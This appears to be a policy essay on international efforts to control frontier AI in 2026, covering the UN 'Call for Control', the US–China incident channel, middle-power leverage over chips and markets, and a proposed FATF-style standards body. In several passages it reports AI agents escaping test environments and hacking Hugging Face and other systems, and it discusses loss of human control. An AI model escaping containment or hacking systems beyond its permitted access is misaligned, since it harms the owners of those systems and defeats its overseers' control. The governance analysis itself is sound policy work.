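The American and Chinese governments, which lead in AI, have proposed nothing as far-reaching as Plan A or a ban on superintelligence. But world leaders discussed the control of AI twice in one week of September 2026. In New York, a group of mostly middle powers asked United Nations members to consider a new international institution. In Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue between their governments.

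### The Call for Control

On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at UN headquarters. Twenty-two leaders signed it at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries included Canada, Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

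The leaders want companies to test advanced models before releasing them and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. Their boldest request is for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

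The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Russia did not sign either, so the Call began without any permanent member of the Security Council or any country with nuclear weapons. India, Japan and South Korea also stayed out. The list remains open, and more than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

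The Call does not bind its signatories, creates no agency and names no thresholds. An institution that brought states together only after a model had crossed a threshold might act too late. Someone would first have to report the crossing, and if AI was already improving itself quickly, diplomats could still be arguing about the first threshold when a model crossed the next. Lower thresholds would give more warning, but governments would then meet often about models that turned out to be harmless.

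The Call is about humans losing control of AI and does not cover one country using AI to control others. Under such standards, evaluators could find a model safe while the country that owned it used it to coerce a neighbour. Verification would still offer some protection against domination, because inspectors inside the leading laboratories could warn other countries that one of them was pulling ahead.

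The signatories also promised to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation explains why this matters in an interview with Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. When she helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, an earlier UN agreement on digital technology, she found that some developing countries suspected AI safety rules would become another Non-Proliferation Treaty that kept a powerful technology from them. Their suspicion is understandable, since the ban that Scher and colleagues drafted would let Washington and Beijing decide who could train advanced models. Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety.

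Some critics think the Call addresses the wrong problem. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. According to Cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he told the news agency AWP that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, whereas the European Union and the United States could use existing laws to hold developers liable. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014 and still have no binding treaty on them, which supports his point about timing.

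### The scientific panel and the Security Council

On the day of the launch, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. The brief warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

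The panel is probably most useful to governments without their own AI laboratories, which otherwise have to rely on companies or great powers to tell them how dangerous the technology is. But Guterres could only encourage AI companies to take part, so the panel may know little about systems the companies keep secret.

Two days later France convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

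ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman also asked governments to prevent any one company or country from concentrating the power of AI in its own hands. This is technically consistent with Amodei's support for a coalition of democracies with lasting military superiority, because a coalition is more than one country. But the difference might seem small to a government outside the coalition.

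The United States opposed any global regulator. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and the next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". Kratsios wanted governments to develop their own expertise and share good practices, and said America wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. Other countries could still gain from such an offer, but Washington would be free to withdraw the benefits.

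China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Without naming the United States, he also warned against technological cliques and major powers that sought "digital hegemony". He wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI and recommended open-source models. Such models reduce other countries' dependence on American suppliers, but they also suit a country that is behind in AI and wants customers. An international institution could not easily control what people do with their copies.

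Because the United States has a veto, the Security Council can't create the institution that the Call's signatories want while Washington opposes it. They could go through the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, or sign a treaty among themselves. Either route could produce an organisation with offices and scientists, but the organisation could not force an American laboratory to give it access.

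### Chinese proposals and warnings

China has proposed its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2025 as a body that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, published in the Indian newspaper The Tribune in September 2026, says India stayed out of the organisation because it distrusts China, which implies that Beijing was by then seeking members.

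India's refusal shows the difficulty of the plan. In 1946 the Soviet Union expected the United States to control any atomic control body in practice, and governments that distrust China could raise the same objection to an organisation that Beijing promoted and hosted in Shanghai. China would reassure them more if the rules let other members overrule it, especially on questions about Chinese laboratories.

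Official Chinese warnings about AI have become more alarming. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post.

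If the Party's leaders share the essay's view, they have a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on trusting Washington. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee suggests another reason, which is that AI able to hack state institutions or spread disorder would threaten the Party's rule. He also points to China's recent AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 as a sign that Beijing treats AI as a national risk. But warnings from the country that is behind are weak evidence of concern, since it would lose less from a general slowdown than the leader would. Inviting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence.

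### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

To prepare for the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for roughly eight hours, and they discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced in its fact sheet a channel for communicating about incidents and a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

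Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the wording the Americans had adopted, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

China's Foreign Ministry published a one-page account with few details. Both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

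Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared that week.

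In an interview about the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go well beyond the two countries' agreement in November 2024, which said only that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Trump also said that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

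| Subject | American document | Chinese document | Officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Yes, September | Yes, September | |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes, September | Yes, September | |
| Keeping AI under human control | | Yes, November | Xi in September and November |
| Humans in military decisions | | | Bessent |
| Joint guardrails | | General promise to cooperate on AI | Trump |

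Nothing here limits what either country can build. The incident channel is still useful, because AI agents that escape from an American laboratory might attack Chinese computers by accident, and Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack. The Tribune compares the channel to the 1963 hotline but notes that American and Soviet leaders both knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has said which AI incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

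### Why the leader gains least from equality

After the September summit, Trump explained his own reluctance. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to others. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice the best estimate of six and a half months.

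The exaggeration matters because how far ahead a leading country thinks it is affects which agreements it will accept. A president who believes his country is 18 months ahead will expect to lose a great deal from equal terms and may think there is time to make AI safe later. If the real lead is six months, he could reject an agreement that would have suited his country. More accurate information might therefore make Washington more willing to negotiate, though it could also make an unrestrained race riskier, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

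American chip policy is also meant to preserve the gap. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China would then get better chips, but it would stay behind for as long as the policy worked.

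Beijing threatened countermeasures, and the Chinese account of the summit didn't mention chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China needs good relations with Trump because divisions inside his administration led to the new controls. Other officials could therefore undo part of what a president offers. According to Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, Trump also has less room to deliver on promises since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

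Countries that are behind have their own reason to distrust a slowdown. Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, suspects that some market leaders want rules that would stop latecomers from catching up. The same concern applies to countries. As in 1946, rivals are unlikely to accept terms that lock in the American lead.

### Reports that neither side can check

Neither government offered inspections at any of these meetings. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work anyway if it set shared warning signs and brakes that governments could enforce. The incident channel currently has neither, so its value depends on whether each side believes the other's calls.

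A hypothetical example shows why it is hard for one government to convince another that an attack by AI agents was an accident. Suppose AI agents from an American company break into a Chinese power network, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered the attack. American officials call to say it was an accident. They would make this call after 90 percent of real accidents, but they would also lie and make it after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. The call should then lower Beijing's estimate only to about 22 percent.

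Suppose the officials must also hand over records that are hard to fake, and that after a deliberate attack they could produce convincing ones only 5 percent of the time. If they do provide convincing records, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate should fall to about 2 percent. Agreeing in advance on what records to keep and share would therefore improve the channel more than a better telephone would. It would also require less openness than a treaty on training, because each side would have to reveal only how one system had failed, not everything it was building.

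Even this much openness will be difficult. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that when the leaders met in November, the head of Nvidia had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. American companies would be reluctant to send Beijing detailed records from their systems, because records that explain an accident could also reveal weaknesses or research methods. The two governments might start with incidents at a few companies and give the full records to a small group of experts from both countries. Those experts would still need permission to talk to each other when relations were at their worst, because the channel would matter most then.

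### Whether the two powers will write everyone's rules

The Tribune calls the Washington channel a "private room" for the two leading powers. They could start by discussing accidents and gradually come to decide what counts as dangerous AI, and the other 191 UN members would then receive definitions that were already settled. The Tribune therefore wants India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" now.

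The two governments share an interest in such control because rules against new builders of advanced AI would reduce the danger from careless competitors and protect the American and Chinese position. The draft ban and Plan A would both leave the main decisions to these two governments.

So far, however, the alleged two-power monopoly on rules is more a risk than a reality. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a definition of an AI incident, and they disagree about open models and export controls. The Tribune itself notes that they compete for customers, which limits how far they can cooperate against everyone else and gives countries like India some bargaining power. The charge would be much stronger if the two began to coordinate export licences or jointly told other countries which models they could train.

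Other governments could make this less likely without blocking talks between Washington and Beijing. They could ask for copies of the definitions and summaries of serious incidents, and offer to host or staff the technical group. Washington and Beijing could agree to that without giving up much, because they would still settle their disputes in private. Other governments would find it far harder to get a vote on the outcome, since that would let weaker countries restrain stronger ones.

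### What middle powers can withhold

The UN institution that the Call's signatories want would have no army or chips of its own, so any power it had would come from its members. Middle powers have customers, chipmaking equipment, and computing power they could pool, which AI companies or the leading states need or might come to need.

LaForge and Orr recommend that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with the members of the European Union, let companies sell AI in their markets only after mandatory testing and independent audits. Suppose a company makes 30 percent of its profits in these markets, and complying would cost it 10 percent of its total profits. It would comply, because refusing would cost three times as much. If only a few small countries took part and accounted for 6 percent of its profits, it would leave those markets.

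Since August the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, because AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

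Customers have much less influence over what happens inside a laboratory. A company could run an intelligence explosion on its own computers before it sold anything, and some lawyers argue that European law already exempts such testing as research. A company might also give up 30 percent of its profits if it thought a delay would make it lose the race to superintelligence. Market rules are therefore better at making ordinary products safer than at restraining the systems most likely to give one country control over others.

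Control of the chip supply has a greater effect. If a country's computing power normally grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world total has, and its suppliers stopped selling it new chips, it would have about 30 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had after one year, and about 9 percent after two. Withholding chipmaking machines would take longer to have an effect, since factories could keep making chips with the machines they already had.

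Each of the main suppliers might be able to stop production alone. A country that supplied something nobody else could make would need partners mainly for protection against American or Chinese retaliation. That protection would be hard to get, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military support and their companies earn a great deal from American customers. Of the countries critical to the supply chain, only the Netherlands and Germany had signed the Call at launch.

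Cutting off the United States would also help China. If the United States had five times as much compute as China and its compute stopped growing, while China's grew 1.9-fold a year, China would catch up in about two and a half years. Allies who wanted to prevent domination would therefore have to restrict both countries at once, and they already restrict China at Washington's request. Their most credible use of the supply chain is probably to bargain with Washington over inspections and voting rights while keeping the controls on China.

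Combined computing power is a weaker threat, because all the countries other than the United States and China together have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute. Miailhe still recommends in The Korea Times that middle powers pool their resources, because many of them want a say in the standards that shape their societies. The Blueprint by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues suggests that middle powers combine specialised data and expert labelling, share some of the early training of models, and concentrate on research that doesn't depend on matching the leaders' scale. These countries may have an advantage in AI for industries that must be able to control and rely on their tools before using them widely.

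Testing is a better first use of shared computers than training a rival to the best American model, because it needs far less computing power. LaForge and Orr want governments to share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. If a hundred countries accepted results from the same facilities, a company could not easily choose the most lenient tester. The testers would still need access to the models, and to get it the countries would again have to use their power over sales and supplies.

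### Trager's standards body

In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Robert Trager (2026) proposed an organisation that could use this leverage without sending inspectors into companies. Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI, but he thinks governments could set up a body for AI safety standards in a few months.

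His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its experts assess whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, and countries that fail go on a grey or black list. Banks that mishandle high-risk customers can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships they need to make dollar payments, so they often stop doing business with blacklisted countries. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

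In May, Wagman had made a similar case in Fortune (2026) for using finance as a model. She argued that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that others could verify, while private companies develop advanced AI on commercial computers around the world. Banks, like AI companies, compete across borders and share dangers that none of them can contain alone.

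Trager's organisation would work in roughly this way:

1. Governments found it with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers.
2. Members agree on safety standards and put them into their own laws.
3. The organisation checks those laws and lists countries that fall short.
4. Members limit trade in AI, chips and chipmaking equipment with the listed countries.

The standards could forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside evaluation of others. They could also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and if people could stop it. FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Trager wants the AI body to respond to new incidents just as quickly.

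The organisation could check whether a country had adopted the standards by reading its published laws. It could learn more about companies' conduct from the firms that rent out computing power, which would look for violations on their systems and report them much as banks report suspicious payments. Every member would impose the same duty, so these firms would have less reason to fear that reporting violations would lose them customers. In time, members could create a worldwide register of compute, according to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a summary of the essay.

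Members could offer advanced models, compute and better trade terms to countries that met the standards. Countries that didn't might lose access to Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese chipmaking materials.

This is more practical than a new inspection agency, but the comparison with finance is imperfect. Countries fear FATF's list largely because banks need dollars and the United States controls access to them. An AI body would have to restrain the United States rather than rely on its backing, and the United States also owns most of the world's compute. But the chip supply chain runs through several countries that could act without Washington, so a coalition would have a source of pressure that it lacks in finance.

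Reports from cloud companies would also have gaps. Unlike banks, which report on their customers, companies such as Google build advanced AI on their own chips and would have to report on themselves. The reports would also reveal little about a government that trained models in its own data centres. Trager accepts that his proposed organisation could not match the verification used in nuclear arms control, and could not stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections. He sees it as preparation for stricter measures and perhaps a treaty organisation.

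He would like the United States and China to join. To attract them, he would give each a permanent seat in a core group that decides by consensus, though neither would be exempt from the rules. But consensus would let either country block its own listing, and the draft ban's Council has the same weakness. Making members stand aside in their own cases would fix this but make the permanent seats less attractive.

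Trager thinks the organisation would be worth creating even without the United States and China. It could reduce the risks from other countries, and American and Chinese companies might follow its standards to keep their access to Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states. This is the strongest part of the proposal, because it gives middle powers something to do before Washington agrees. The proposal is more limited as a protection against domination, because a country could meet every safety standard and still build an overwhelming lead. A strict rule on AI that improves itself would make a very sudden lead less likely.

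The G20 is an obvious place to found such a body. Trump hosts its summit in Miami this month, and Britain takes over the presidency next year. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 work and seek a single set of global standards. But the G20 decides by consensus, so the United States could block even a short founding paragraph in its declarations. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common safety agenda to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, where willing governments could sign their own declaration. It would have far more influence if Japan, South Korea and Taiwan signed, but none of the three was among the Call's first signatories.
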